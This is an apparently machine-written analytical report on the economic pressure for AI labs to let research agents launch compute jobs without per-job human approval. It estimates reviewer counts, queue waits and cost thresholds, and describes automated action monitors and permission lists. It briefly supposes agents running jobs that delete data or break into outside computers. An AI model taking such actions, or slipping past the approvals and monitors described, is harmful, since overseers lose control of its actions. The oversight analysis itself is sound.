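# Economic pressure to let AI research agents launch experiments without human approval of each job

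## How experiments are started inside an AI company, and where a person can approve them

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic improve their models largely by experiment. A researcher changes something in how a model learns, trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares the two. During 2026, research agents have taken on a growing share of this work. These are AI systems that carry out research over many steps, including writing code, starting jobs and reading the results. A job is one run on the company's computing cluster, such as a training run, an evaluation (a test of what a model can do) or a data-processing task.

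A company that lets agents start jobs has to decide who approves them. Under per-job approval, a person must approve each job before it starts. This takes staff time and makes the agent wait, and both problems grow with the number of agents. The company can instead give an agent a discretionary budget, an amount of compute (computing capacity, often counted in chip-hours) or money that the agent may spend on jobs without asking. This report examines the economic pressure to move from per-job approval to discretionary budgets. The strength of that pressure depends a good deal on what exactly the person approves, and seeing the options requires following an experiment from the idea to the cluster and back.

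### From idea to result

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits AI R&D into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. This account roughly follows *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), for which Owen interviewed AI researchers about their daily work.

In an invented but ordinary case, a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more from its training text if software removed near-duplicate passages more strictly. She writes a short proposal or just mentions the idea to her team. Once she or an agent has written the filter code, a configuration file for the training run, and a test of whether the new model beats the old one, the experiment needs chips to run on.

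The request goes to the scheduler, the software that matches waiting jobs to free machines. In Slurm, an open-source scheduler common in research computing, a request typically specifies how many chips the job needs, the maximum time it can run and which team's account to charge. If the request is within the account's limits, the job joins a queue ordered by a priority score. Administrators can base this score on how long the job has waited, how much of its share the team has recently used, the job's size and its priority class. A short job far down the queue may start early if it fits into a gap without delaying the larger jobs ahead of it. AI companies publish little about their own schedulers, and the details surely differ, but a shared cluster needs some version of accounts, limits and a queue.

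This software does not assess whether the experiment is worth running. However, Slurm can hold a job until somebody releases it, so a company that wanted per-job approval would not have to build much. The main expense would be finding people to release the jobs.

The accounts are based on team allocations, the shares of the cluster that management assigns to each group. OpenAI's November report, the second of two called *Research acceleration* (2026), gives indirect evidence of these allocations. OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute, and the question only makes sense if teams have a share of compute to trade.

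Other jobs also take over chips quickly when one kind of job stops. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted the use of Astra, then its most advanced model, after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the first of the two reports, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. This is one week at one company, and OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution. If it is typical, though, waiting for approval delays an experiment but seldom leaves chips idle, because other jobs use them.

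Once the job starts, someone has to monitor it. This takes very little work for a small run, but for a large one Chan and colleagues describe rules of thumb and interventions made during the run. Researchers then analyze the results and decide whether to repeat the experiment at a larger size, which is the decision that matters most for the budget. They start with small runs because those are cheap, but a gain in a small model can disappear in a large one. A promising filter therefore goes through several rounds of increasing size before anyone trusts it in a core training run, one that produces a model for release.

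Jobs vary enormously in size. A quick check that the code works might take five minutes on one chip. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million chip-hours, according to Meta's 2024 model card, which is some 370 million times as much. Larger runs have surely followed, but Chan and colleagues note that many leading companies stopped disclosing the compute behind their pre-training (the first and usually largest phase of training) in 2024. They also point out that pre-training takes months of planning and dedicated hardware reservations. Nobody starts such a run just by adding a request to the queue. Yet both the five-minute check and the frontier run are jobs under the definition above, so a rule that a person must approve every job applies to both.

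### Four things a person may approve

The researcher's manager, or the researcher herself if an agent does the work, can give consent at four levels.

A person can approve a research goal, such as finding out whether stricter removal of duplicates helps, or a budget, such as permission to use up to 4,000 chip-hours a week on that goal. She can also approve each job after seeing its code, configuration and request for chips. Or she can approve each action, meaning a single step by an agent, such as editing a file, running a command or opening a network connection. Agents take some actions before a job starts and others inside it, when the job itself runs an agent, as an evaluation of a coding agent does.

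The following example, in which all the numbers are assumed, shows how much work each of these makes. An agent spends two weeks, or ten working days, on the duplicates question. It submits 200 quick tests of six minutes on one chip, 36 small training runs of five hours on eight chips, and four larger runs of 24 hours on 64 chips to confirm the result. That makes 240 jobs and about 7,600 chip-hours. The agent takes 40 actions for every job, including the edits beforehand and reading the logs afterwards.

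| What the person approves | Approvals in two weeks | Per working day |
|---|---|---|
| The research goal | 1 | 0.1 |
| A weekly budget | 2 | 0.2 |
| Each job | 240 | 24 |
| Each action | 9,600 | 960 |

The experiment is the same in every row. A reviewer who gets 24 requests a day can do other work between them. With 960 a day, she would have to decide on one every 30 seconds for eight hours to keep up with a single agent on a single project.

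The four confirmation runs use 81% of the chip-hours, and the 200 quick tests together use 0.3%. A person who approves only jobs of more than 50 chips therefore makes four decisions and still reviews most of the compute. She may not review most of the danger, though, because a six-minute test can contain a harmful command as easily as a long run can.

Outside the big companies, people already run some research by approving the goal and the budget and leaving the rest to AI agents. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a twelve-week trial on the platform alphaXiv in which almost 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies. People set the general directions and the budgets for model use, and supplied the compute. The agents formed the hypotheses, designed the experiments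 and worked with the results. They often picked familiar topics and small variations on existing tests, so part of the human work moved from before the experiments to afterward, when people had to find out which results deserved attention.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test from the research institute Epoch AI, which asked recent models to find a new training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. This result supports having a person review the plan before the money is spent. It is weaker evidence for reviewing every job, because a series of individually sensible jobs can still add up to a mediocre project.

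Ordinary coding work shows a similar division. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Those sessions come from many occupations and are not direct evidence about jobs on a research cluster. But if research follows the same pattern, choosing which job to run is a decision about how to do the work, and it will tend to shift to the agent unless a rule keeps it with a person.

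Code review is easy to confuse with job approval. Software companies usually require someone to review code before it enters the shared codebase, and at Anthropic this review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Code review overlaps only partly with job approval, because researchers commonly run experiments from private copies of the code that never enter the shared codebase, and code that has passed review can later launch a thousand jobs.

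### Epoch AI's task list and its scale of automation

Companies have begun to describe how much of their research AI does, and they mostly use a vocabulary from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from O\*NET, the standard American database of occupations and the tasks in them. Epoch AI lists over sixty tasks of AI research in six phases:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources
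- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployments, outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status, decisions

Per-job approval does not fit clearly into any one phase. The three subcategories of Run are monitoring runs, keeping the hardware healthy and keeping live services stable, all of which concern systems already in operation. Choosing whether to give a particular run chips is closer to Decide, but most decisions in that phase are bigger. This unclear fit may be one reason why so little of the published data bears on per-job approval.

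OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents by this scheme and found growth in every phase between January and August 2026, though high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. This is consistent with people setting goals and agents carrying them out. But the measure is rough because OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of text a model produces, and choosing a research direction can take a dozen tokens while writing a data pipeline takes many thousands.

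For each task Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates it, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then, for looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
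| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects the course and approves outputs |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement |

At level 4, the supervisor approves the outputs of a finished task, and the definition doesn't require a person to approve each job the agent runs. In the example above, the researcher asks the agent whether stricter filtering helps, checks on it twice, tells it to drop one line of tests, and accepts or rejects the write-up two weeks later. This fully meets the definition of level 4, even though 240 jobs have run without her approval. A company that required her to approve each job could also call the work level 4, as long as the agent did most of it. Level 3 is closer to per-job approval because the person still makes the decisions as the work proceeds, but it doesn't require approval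 before each run either.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports the best-known figure built on the scale: Anthropic puts 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at level 3 or above. No measured area reached level 5. Anthropic derived the ratings from internal work records such as Slack messages, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. Even if the 26% is exactly right, it measures only how much of the work Claude leads, and a person could have approved nearly all of the jobs or nearly none.

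### What companies have made public

OpenAI is fairly explicit that people still make the largest decisions. According to the September report, they choose what the research should aim at and which ideas and findings deserve more work, and they decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI researchers' statements about individual models mostly agree. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they named as central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, some of them described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers also complained of low-quality agent work that needs close review before anyone scales it up, so at least some of them treat scale-up as a point where a person should check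 the work.

The closest evidence on individual jobs comes from OpenAI, which reported in November that agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 35% of tasks that involved launching them. Researchers therefore do ask agents to launch training runs. The figures don't establish that any of those launches went ahead without a person's approval, because a researcher who clicks "allow" may not count as having helped. The low success rate gives OpenAI a practical reason, apart from safety, to keep people involved in launches for now, but that reason will weaken as the rate improves.

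Anthropic has disclosed more about how it uses software to check individual actions. Mint reports that an automated monitor examines every action by agents on the company's most-used internal platform before the action takes effect, usually within seconds, and that a second system reviews activity afterwards and refers about 50 cases a week to people at Anthropic.

There is also slight evidence that humans approve the biggest jobs. Chan and colleagues mention "training run sign-offs" as an example of an existing approval procedure for major decisions, to which a company could attach a survey on the role of AI. They do not say which companies have such sign-offs or how large a run must be to need one.

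No AI company is known to have published a rule for who approves ordinary jobs, which fall between major runs that need sign-off and single commands that are checked automatically. Such a rule may well exist in a policy document or a system card. The companies must have some practice, since their clusters enforce limits of one kind or another. Outsiders can sometimes learn about such things under an agreement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessing the risk from misaligned agents (agents that pursue aims their developers did not intend) inside those companies. Without public documentation, any claim that the industry has already abandoned per-job approval, or still relies on it, is a guess.

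### Permission lists and the oversight gap

To remedy this ignorance with little effort, Chan and colleagues propose that each company keep an "AI permission list", a record of which actions its AI systems may take and what level of human review or approval, if any, each action needs. Their examples of actions are changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and gaining access to sensitive systems or data. Each entry would give the default rule and any notable exceptions. They rate the idea as moderately to highly feasible because a company that runs research agents has to make these decisions anyway and would only have to write them down in one place.

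The list is one of fourteen measures in their paper. The idea of an oversight gap connects many of them and helps explain the list's purpose. The gap is the amount of oversight the research process needs (oversight demand) minus the amount it actually gets (oversight achieved). Oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, staff time and tools available for oversight, is a separate quantity, because a company can leave capacity unused through negligence or to save money.

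In the example of the duplicates, suppose the company thinks its staff should review the 40 jobs that are larger than a quick test. The staff have time to review 60 jobs but review only 15. Hiring more reviewers would not close this gap of 25 jobs, because the staff already have time to review all 40. The numbers in real cases will not be this clear. Chan and colleagues discuss only changes in demand, not its absolute level, because people disagree about how much research speed to give up for safety.

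Agents can narrow or widen the gap. They free researchers' time for review, leave extensive logs of their work, and may help build better checking tools. But they also generate more experiments, code and decisions per day than people can, possibly with more errors, and researchers who no longer do the hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they would need to spot a bad job. Chan and colleagues concede that researchers could spend the freed time advancing the models' capabilities instead of reviewing, which would further raise the demand for oversight. That seems the more likely use of the time in a company that competes on the strength of its models.

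A permission list mainly helps in judging how much oversight is needed. If agents may take significant actions without review, the company needs more oversight of other kinds, unless the agents are reliable enough to need less. The list alone would not show which is the case. Its entries could also be too broad to be useful. "Initiating training runs" covers everything from a few chip-minutes to tens of millions of chip-hours, so a useful list would need at least a size threshold, and perhaps a separate entry for jobs with network access. Chan and colleagues expect companies to regard detailed lists as sensitive because they could reveal security practices and weak points, but think high-level summaries would be less so.

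Their most serious reservation is that practice may differ from the written rule. Managers may grant exceptions freely, and human approval may be perfunctory. The entry "human approval required" would be accurate both for a reviewer who studies four large runs and for one who approves 240 requests without opening them. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how many requests each reviewer receives, how long she spends on them and how often she refuses.

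## How the number of jobs outgrows the people who could approve them

No AI company publishes how many jobs its agents submit or how many people review them, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish how many agents they run or how long the agents run. With a few assumptions, those figures give a rough estimate of how many requests their staff would have to review if every job needed approval.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

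OpenAI measures agent activity in agent-workdays, each of which is eight hours of running time by one agent. According to its September report, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. That is 24.8 agent-hours, or about one agent running day and night for each person at work. Before June, the agents' total running time was still less than the total time people worked. Running time does not measure output, though, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown a matching rise in scientific results.

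The October figure is 5.7, which Infobae reports is per researcher per calendar day, weekends included, while the August figure is per day of human work. If researchers work five days out of seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per workday, or 2.6 times the August figure after two months. Comparing the two figures without this adjustment gives a rise of 84%, which is too low. Infobae reports elevenfold growth since May, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on iXBT, gives the starting value as 0.5.

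Spending has also grown. OpenAI values its researchers' agent use at the list prices outside customers pay. The September column comes from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Agent use per researcher per day | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

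These sums cover the agents' own use of AI models but not the chips their jobs occupy. By this measure, an agent that spends a day reading a large codebase can cost more than one that launches fifty training runs.

Use also varies widely between researchers. In October a researcher at the 90th percentile used almost ten times as much as the median researcher. At the busiest moment of a typical day, over two thirds of researchers had four or more agents working simultaneously, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the iXBT article adds that over 10% ran at least 16. OpenAI's September count of simultaneous agents included subagents, which an agent starts by itself to handle part of a task. The figures also count everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including project managers and people who build infrastructure, so those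 who run experiments all day may well use more agents than the average suggests.

OpenAI's closest measure to a job count is the number of experiments per active experimenter, which in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise correlates with adoption of Codex, but that its available compute has also grown significantly since 2025. The added compute would have allowed more experiments even without agents. One experiment can also consist of many jobs, as the 240 jobs in the duplicates project showed, so a count of experiments probably understates the number of approvals needed.

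### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Anthropic counted around 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the number as over 30,000. Neither figure includes any agents on other platforms.

The figure of 30,000 counts the agents running at one moment. If one agent finishes after twenty minutes and another replaces it, the count stays the same, although both may have submitted jobs. To estimate daily jobs from this figure, one needs to know how many jobs are submitted per 24 hours of agent running time, however many agents share those hours.

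Anthropic also analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August. If 30,000 agents were running at any time and made all of these decisions, each made one about every 80 seconds, day and night. The company's automated monitor blocks about one in 47,000 decisions.

The better-known figure, that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, is of little use for counting jobs. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into a tree with 378 narrow task types at its lowest level. Claude studied how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. The Rundown AI adds that the index weights tasks by human working time. Submitting a job takes a person about a minute, so having agents submit every job in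 the company would barely change the index.

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis of the speed of its AI progress in the coming weeks. That analysis may include newer figures.

### How many reviewers it would take

The number of full-time reviewers a company needs is

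reviewers = (agents × jobs per agent per day × minutes per review) ÷ minutes in a reviewer's day

Anthropic has 30,000 agents. If we assume that each agent submits 2 jobs a day, each review takes 5 minutes and a reviewer works 480 minutes a day, then the agents submit 60,000 jobs a day, which take 300,000 minutes to review, and the company needs 625 reviewers.

That number is a minimum, because it leaves no time for breaks or meetings and is based on reviewers working seven days a week, as the agents do. With a five-day week, the company needs 875 reviewers.

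Approving every decision would take far more people than approving every job. At 10 seconds each, 1 billion decisions take 2.8 million hours to approve. August 2026 had 21 working days, or 168 working hours per person, so Anthropic would have needed about 17,000 full-time reviewers. Hiring 875 people to approve jobs would be expensive, but a company with Anthropic's revenue could do it if it thought the approvals were worth the money. It is hard to imagine any company hiring 17,000 people to approve decisions.

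Growth makes human approval much harder, because the number of reviewers needed rises in direct proportion to the number of agents. If Anthropic's agents multiplied as fast as OpenAI's agent-hours seem to have done between August and October, 875 reviewers would have to grow to about 2,300 after two months and 5,900 after four. New reviewers also need training before they can tell a sensible job from a bad one, while a company can start another thousand agents in an afternoon.

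A company could avoid hiring anyone by having each researcher approve her own agents' jobs. OpenAI's 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day equal 1.9 agents running around the clock. Under the same assumptions, these agents submit just under four jobs a day, and approving a week's worth would take the average researcher about 27 minutes per working day, which is annoying but tolerable.

Approving jobs would also fit in with some of the approver's existing work. In OpenAI's September figures, a person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, so some approvals would come when the approver was already looking at the agent's work. Agents have also freed up a little staff time. Several OpenAI teams that held regular sessions to help researchers with broken experiments report falling attendance, and one has stopped holding them.

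Among the heaviest users, a researcher who kept 16 agents running around the clock would spend 3.7 hours of every working day on approvals. These users' agents probably run the most experiments, and a company would least want to slow them down. If growth continued, three more rises like the one between August and October would increase the average researcher's 27 minutes to about seven and a half hours. Nobody knows whether usage will keep growing at this rate, and the cost of running the agents is some reason to think it won't.

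### Whether more agents mean more jobs

The weakest part of these estimates is the assumption of two jobs per agent per day. Much of what agents do never reaches the scheduler, including writing code, reading files, answering technical questions and watching runs that are already under way. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* describes writing research and infrastructure code as by far the largest use of OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said two other uses, technical help and monitoring runs, had grown notably since January. Some of Anthropic's 30,000 agents do engineering work that may have nothing to do with experiments. A company could therefore double its number of agents with hardly any increase in jobs.

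This objection is right about the agent counts, since 30,000 agents does not mean 30,000 experiments, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect few jobs. Code for an experiment has to run before anyone knows whether it works, and 200 of the 240 jobs in the duplicates project were quick tests of that kind. Some companies may let agents run such tests on a machine outside the shared cluster, and a rule about cluster jobs would not apply to those. If the tests do go through the cluster, a few agents could produce many requests.

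A shortage of chips doesn't reduce the number of jobs by much either. The size of the cluster limits the number of large runs, but the 200 quick tests used only 0.3% of that project's chip-hours. A company with no compute to spare could still get thousands of requests a day for jobs that take a few minutes each.

The table below shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions. The rate of 24 jobs a day comes from the duplicates project. Every row assumes that each review takes 5 minutes and that reviewers work every day.

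| Agents that submit jobs | Jobs per agent per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (one in ten) | 2 | 63 |
| 30,000 (all) | 2 | 625 |
| 3,000 (one in ten) | 24 | 750 |
| 30,000 (all) | 24 | 7,500 |

If only one agent in ten runs experiments, the company needs a tenth as many reviewers, but more jobs per agent could offset that reduction. The estimates range from a medium-sized department of reviewers to an entire workforce. The companies could settle the question by using their own scheduler logs to count the jobs that came from agents and measure their size. Until one of them publishes such a count, the published figures support only the weaker claim that agent activity is growing far faster than any company could hire reviewers, and that the number of jobs is probably growing with it, though more slowly.

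### Why waits grow before reviewers run out of time

A company that hired exactly 625 reviewers for 625 reviewers' worth of requests would still have a serious problem, because requests arrive unevenly. A reviewer who is idle at 9:10 cannot use that time to review the six requests that arrive at 11:00. The higher the reviewer load, meaning the share of reviewers' available time that incoming requests take up, the less spare time reviewers have to clear a backlog.

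Queueing theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with waiting lines, gives the average wait for the simplest case: one reviewer who handles requests in order of arrival. Let *s* be the average length of a review, *ρ* the load and *W* the average wait before a review begins. A request spends *W* + *s* minutes in the system, and in that time new requests bring in *ρ*(*W* + *s*) minutes of work. If the line is neither growing nor shrinking over the long run, a request leaves behind, on average, as much work as it found on arrival, and the work it found is what it had to wait for. So *W* = *ρ*(*W* + *s*), which rearranges to

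*W* = *s* × *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, and that many reviews are short while a few are long. At 5 minutes per review, one reviewer can handle at most 96 requests in an eight-hour day.

| Load | Requests per day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 77 | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 86 | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 91 | 95 minutes |

Raising the number of requests from 77 to 91 a day, an increase of less than a fifth, makes the average wait almost five times as long. A reviewer who is busy 95% of the time can still handle every request, but the agents wait more than an hour and a half for a decision that takes five minutes. These are long-run averages for a queue that carries over from one day to the next, so if a reviewer became busier, the wait would grow gradually over several weeks.

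To keep the average wait at 20 minutes, the company has to leave a fifth of each reviewer's time free. That raises the number of reviewers it needs from 875 to about 1,100 if each has a separate queue.

If every review took exactly five minutes, the waits would be half as long as in the simple case. But agents often want to try many settings of the same experiment at once. If requests came in batches of ten, the average wait at 80% load would rise from 20 minutes to more than two hours, even if the total number of requests stayed the same. The reviewer could sensibly avoid this by looking at a batch of near-identical jobs once and approving all ten, but she would no longer be approving each job separately.

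Sharing a queue helps much more. If ten reviewers take requests from one common line, the average wait at 95% load falls from 95 minutes to about 8, because a request waits only when all ten are busy. A large central team could therefore work close to full capacity without much delay, provided any reviewer can judge any job. The researcher who set the agent its goal knows whether a job makes sense, but requests that only she can approve must wait whenever she is busy. A reviewer from the central team answers sooner but has to judge an unfamiliar experiment.

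### Nights and weekends

Agents can work around the clock, while a reviewer with ordinary office hours is available for 40 of the 168 hours in a week. If agents submit requests evenly through the week, 76% of the requests arrive when the reviewer is not at work.

Even a reviewer who decided every request the moment she saw it would leave long waits if she worked only from nine to five, Monday to Friday. Requests that arrived during her hours wouldn't wait at all, but the rest would wait 20 hours on average, largely because of the weekend. The average over all requests would be about 15 hours, far longer than the 95-minute wait in the table.

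A real reviewer also has to work through the requests that built up while she was away. If her agents submit 40 requests every calendar day and each takes 5 minutes to review, they take up only 58% of her working week. But about 107 requests are waiting on Monday morning, which is almost nine hours of work, and new ones keep arriving while she reads them. She doesn't catch up until about two o'clock on Tuesday afternoon, even if she does nothing else until then.

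How many requests arrive at night depends on when the agents run, which the published figures don't make clear. Infobae's figure of 5.7 agent-workdays is an average over calendar days, so it would be the same if most of the agents stopped at midnight. Anthropic's count of agents "at any given time" suggests steady activity, but it could be an average of busy afternoons and quiet nights. If agents run mostly while their researchers are at work, fewer requests arrive at night, but the company also makes little use of the hours when agents have an obvious advantage over people.

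A company can staff reviews around the clock. At five minutes each, 60,000 jobs a day keep an average of 208 reviewers busy at any moment, and covering all 168 hours of the week with 40-hour shifts takes the same 875 reviewers as before. For a central team, night cover is therefore mostly a matter of scheduling, and offices in other time zones make it easier. But a researcher who approves her own agents' jobs has to sleep. Before going home, she can read through the jobs an agent plans to run overnight and approve them together. If the agent is to choose its third job after seeing the results of the first two, however, she has to approve a range of possible jobs and a limit on their total size, which gives the agent a discretionary budget until morning.

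## What an approval costs and what it saves

An agent that chooses its own jobs overnight will sometimes run one that a person would have stopped. Whether the company should pay someone to stop such jobs is a matter of arithmetic. Approval pays when the waste and harm it prevents on average are worth more than the reviewer's time plus the cost of the delay:

*q* × *C* + *h* > *r* + *d*

Here *C* is the job's compute cost, *q* is the share of jobs that the reviewer stops and that would have been useless, *h* is the average harm that one review prevents, *r* is the cost of the review and *d* is the cost of the delay.

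### The size below which approval loses money

Suppose a reviewer costs the company $300 an hour and spends 5 minutes on each request, so each review costs $25. She stops one job in ten, and all the jobs she stops would have been useless. If we leave out delay and harm for now, reviewing a $100 job prevents $10 of wasted spending on average, and reviewing a $1,000 job prevents $100. Review breaks even when a job costs $250, and the company saves money by letting cheaper jobs run without approval.

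Renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At that price, $250 buys about 106 chip-hours, or about 13 hours on a machine with eight chips. The figures for the duplicates project are below.

| Type of job | Number | Compute cost of each | Cost of reviewing all | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
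| Quick tests | 200 | $0.24 | $5,000 | $5 |
| Small training runs | 36 | $94 | $900 | $338 |
| Confirmation runs | 4 | $3,610 | $100 | $1,444 |

Reviewing all 240 jobs costs $6,000 and saves about $1,800. Reviewing only the four confirmation runs costs $100 and still saves about $1,400.

No company is known to have published how often its reviewers stop useless jobs, so the one in ten is a guess. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives an idea of how far off it could be. In March 2024 its interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies how much faster their experiments would go without any bugs, and the answers ranged from 5% faster to five times as fast. If experiments would go only 5% faster, bugs take up about 5% of the time, and a reviewer can't save 10% by catching them. If they would go twice as fast, bugs take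 up half the time, and a reviewer who catches one in five saves 10%.

Researchers also usually run large experiments at a small size first, so they lose little time to bugs in the large runs. A reviewer will therefore probably find the fewest useless jobs among the large ones, although stopping one of those saves the most money. If she stopped only one large job in fifty, the limit for those jobs would be $1,250, and the confirmation runs would still be worth reviewing.

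The person approving a job also has to judge better than the agent, which has presumably decided that the job is worth running. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of this kind of judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement in general. But the best model of November 2025 scored only 51%, so a person's second opinion may become less useful with each new model.

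Reviewers also refuse some good jobs. If a reviewer wrongly refuses one good job in every fifty requests, and each of those jobs would have been worth twice the cost of its compute, the net saving falls to 8% of a job's cost and the limit rises to $313. If an agent usually notices a useless run halfway through and stops it, the reviewer saves only half of that run's cost, and the limit doubles from $250 to $500.

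A limit based on size treats all $1,000 jobs alike, although some look much riskier than others at a glance. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive a rule for a reviewer who glances at a piece of AI work, estimates the probability *π* that it contains an error, and examines it properly only if

*π* > *θ* ÷ (*κ* × *K*)

In this rule, *θ* is the cost of a minute of her time, including the delay to everything else in the queue. *K* is the loss if she misses an error, and *κ* is the rate at which each minute of review reduces the remaining risk. If a minute costs $5, five minutes of review halve the risk, and the job costs $1,000, she should review it when its chance of being useless exceeds 3.6%. If a long queue raises the cost of a minute to $20, the threshold rises to 14%. A job with a 10% chance of being useless gets about seven minutes of review on a quiet day and none on a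 busy one, even if she is equally attentive on both.

In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, risky work becomes more common, reviews take longer, and the queue grows. The threshold rises from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer lets more through as the work gets worse. This is a theoretical result with chosen numbers, but the incentive behind it seems realistic.

Jobs also build on each other. If the filter code has a bug and nobody looks at the first test, the next thirty runs may inherit it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a formula for the share of an agent's actions that a company should leave unreviewed. If errors don't spread, the answer is all or nothing: the company should review every action if the expected harm from one exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise none. If they do spread, the best share can lie in between:

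*a* = (*c* − *e*) ÷ (2 × *β* × *e*)

Here *c* is the cost of reviewing an action, *e* is the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed, and *β* measures how strongly errors spread. In one example, where *e* is roughly a third of *c* and *β* is 1.5, the company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed and check the rest. This supports spot-checking some jobs below the size limit, especially early ones that many others depend on.

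### Adding a small chance of serious harm

The only loss counted so far is wasted compute. A job can also do serious harm, for example by deleting another team's data or breaking into a computer outside the company. Suppose such an accident costs the company $1 million and a reviewer would recognise half of the jobs that lead to one. The second column of the table uses the previous section's estimate of 60,000 jobs a day.

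| Chance of an accident per job | Accidents without review | Harm prevented per review | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $0 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | One every 17 days | $0.50 | $245 |
| 1 in 100,000 | One every 40 hours | $5 | $200 |
| 1 in 20,000 | Three a day | $25 | $0 |

In the last row, even a quick test that uses 24 cents of compute justifies a $25 review. But a company that had three accidents a day, each costing $1 million, would have stopped its agents well before it hired reviewers. At this volume of jobs, accidents of this size are therefore a poor reason to review every job.

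Much larger accidents could justify reviewing every job. If an accident did $1 billion of damage, the reviews would pay for themselves at a chance of one in 20 million per job, or about one disaster every eleven months. They would cost $1.5 million a day. If the disaster came once a century instead, the limit would go back up to $248. No company can tell from its own experience which rate is closer to the truth, so the choice depends on judgement about events that haven't happened yet. The company's calculation also leaves out any harm to other people that it doesn't expect to pay for.

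A job's size is a poor predictor of this kind of risk. Suppose the chance of a million-dollar accident averages 1 in 100,000, but all the dangerous jobs are among the 5% that have network access. For those jobs the chance is 1 in 5,000, and each review prevents $100 of harm on average, so all of them are worth reviewing. The $250 limit applies again to the other 95%. A company that can identify the dangerous kinds of job therefore gets much more safety for the same money.

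### What an hour of agent research costs

A $25 review is less likely to pay for itself when the experiment is cheap, and some agent research is very cheap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work on an AI safety problem. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model well on examples labeled by a weaker model, which gets some of the labels wrong. This stands in for the future problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people.

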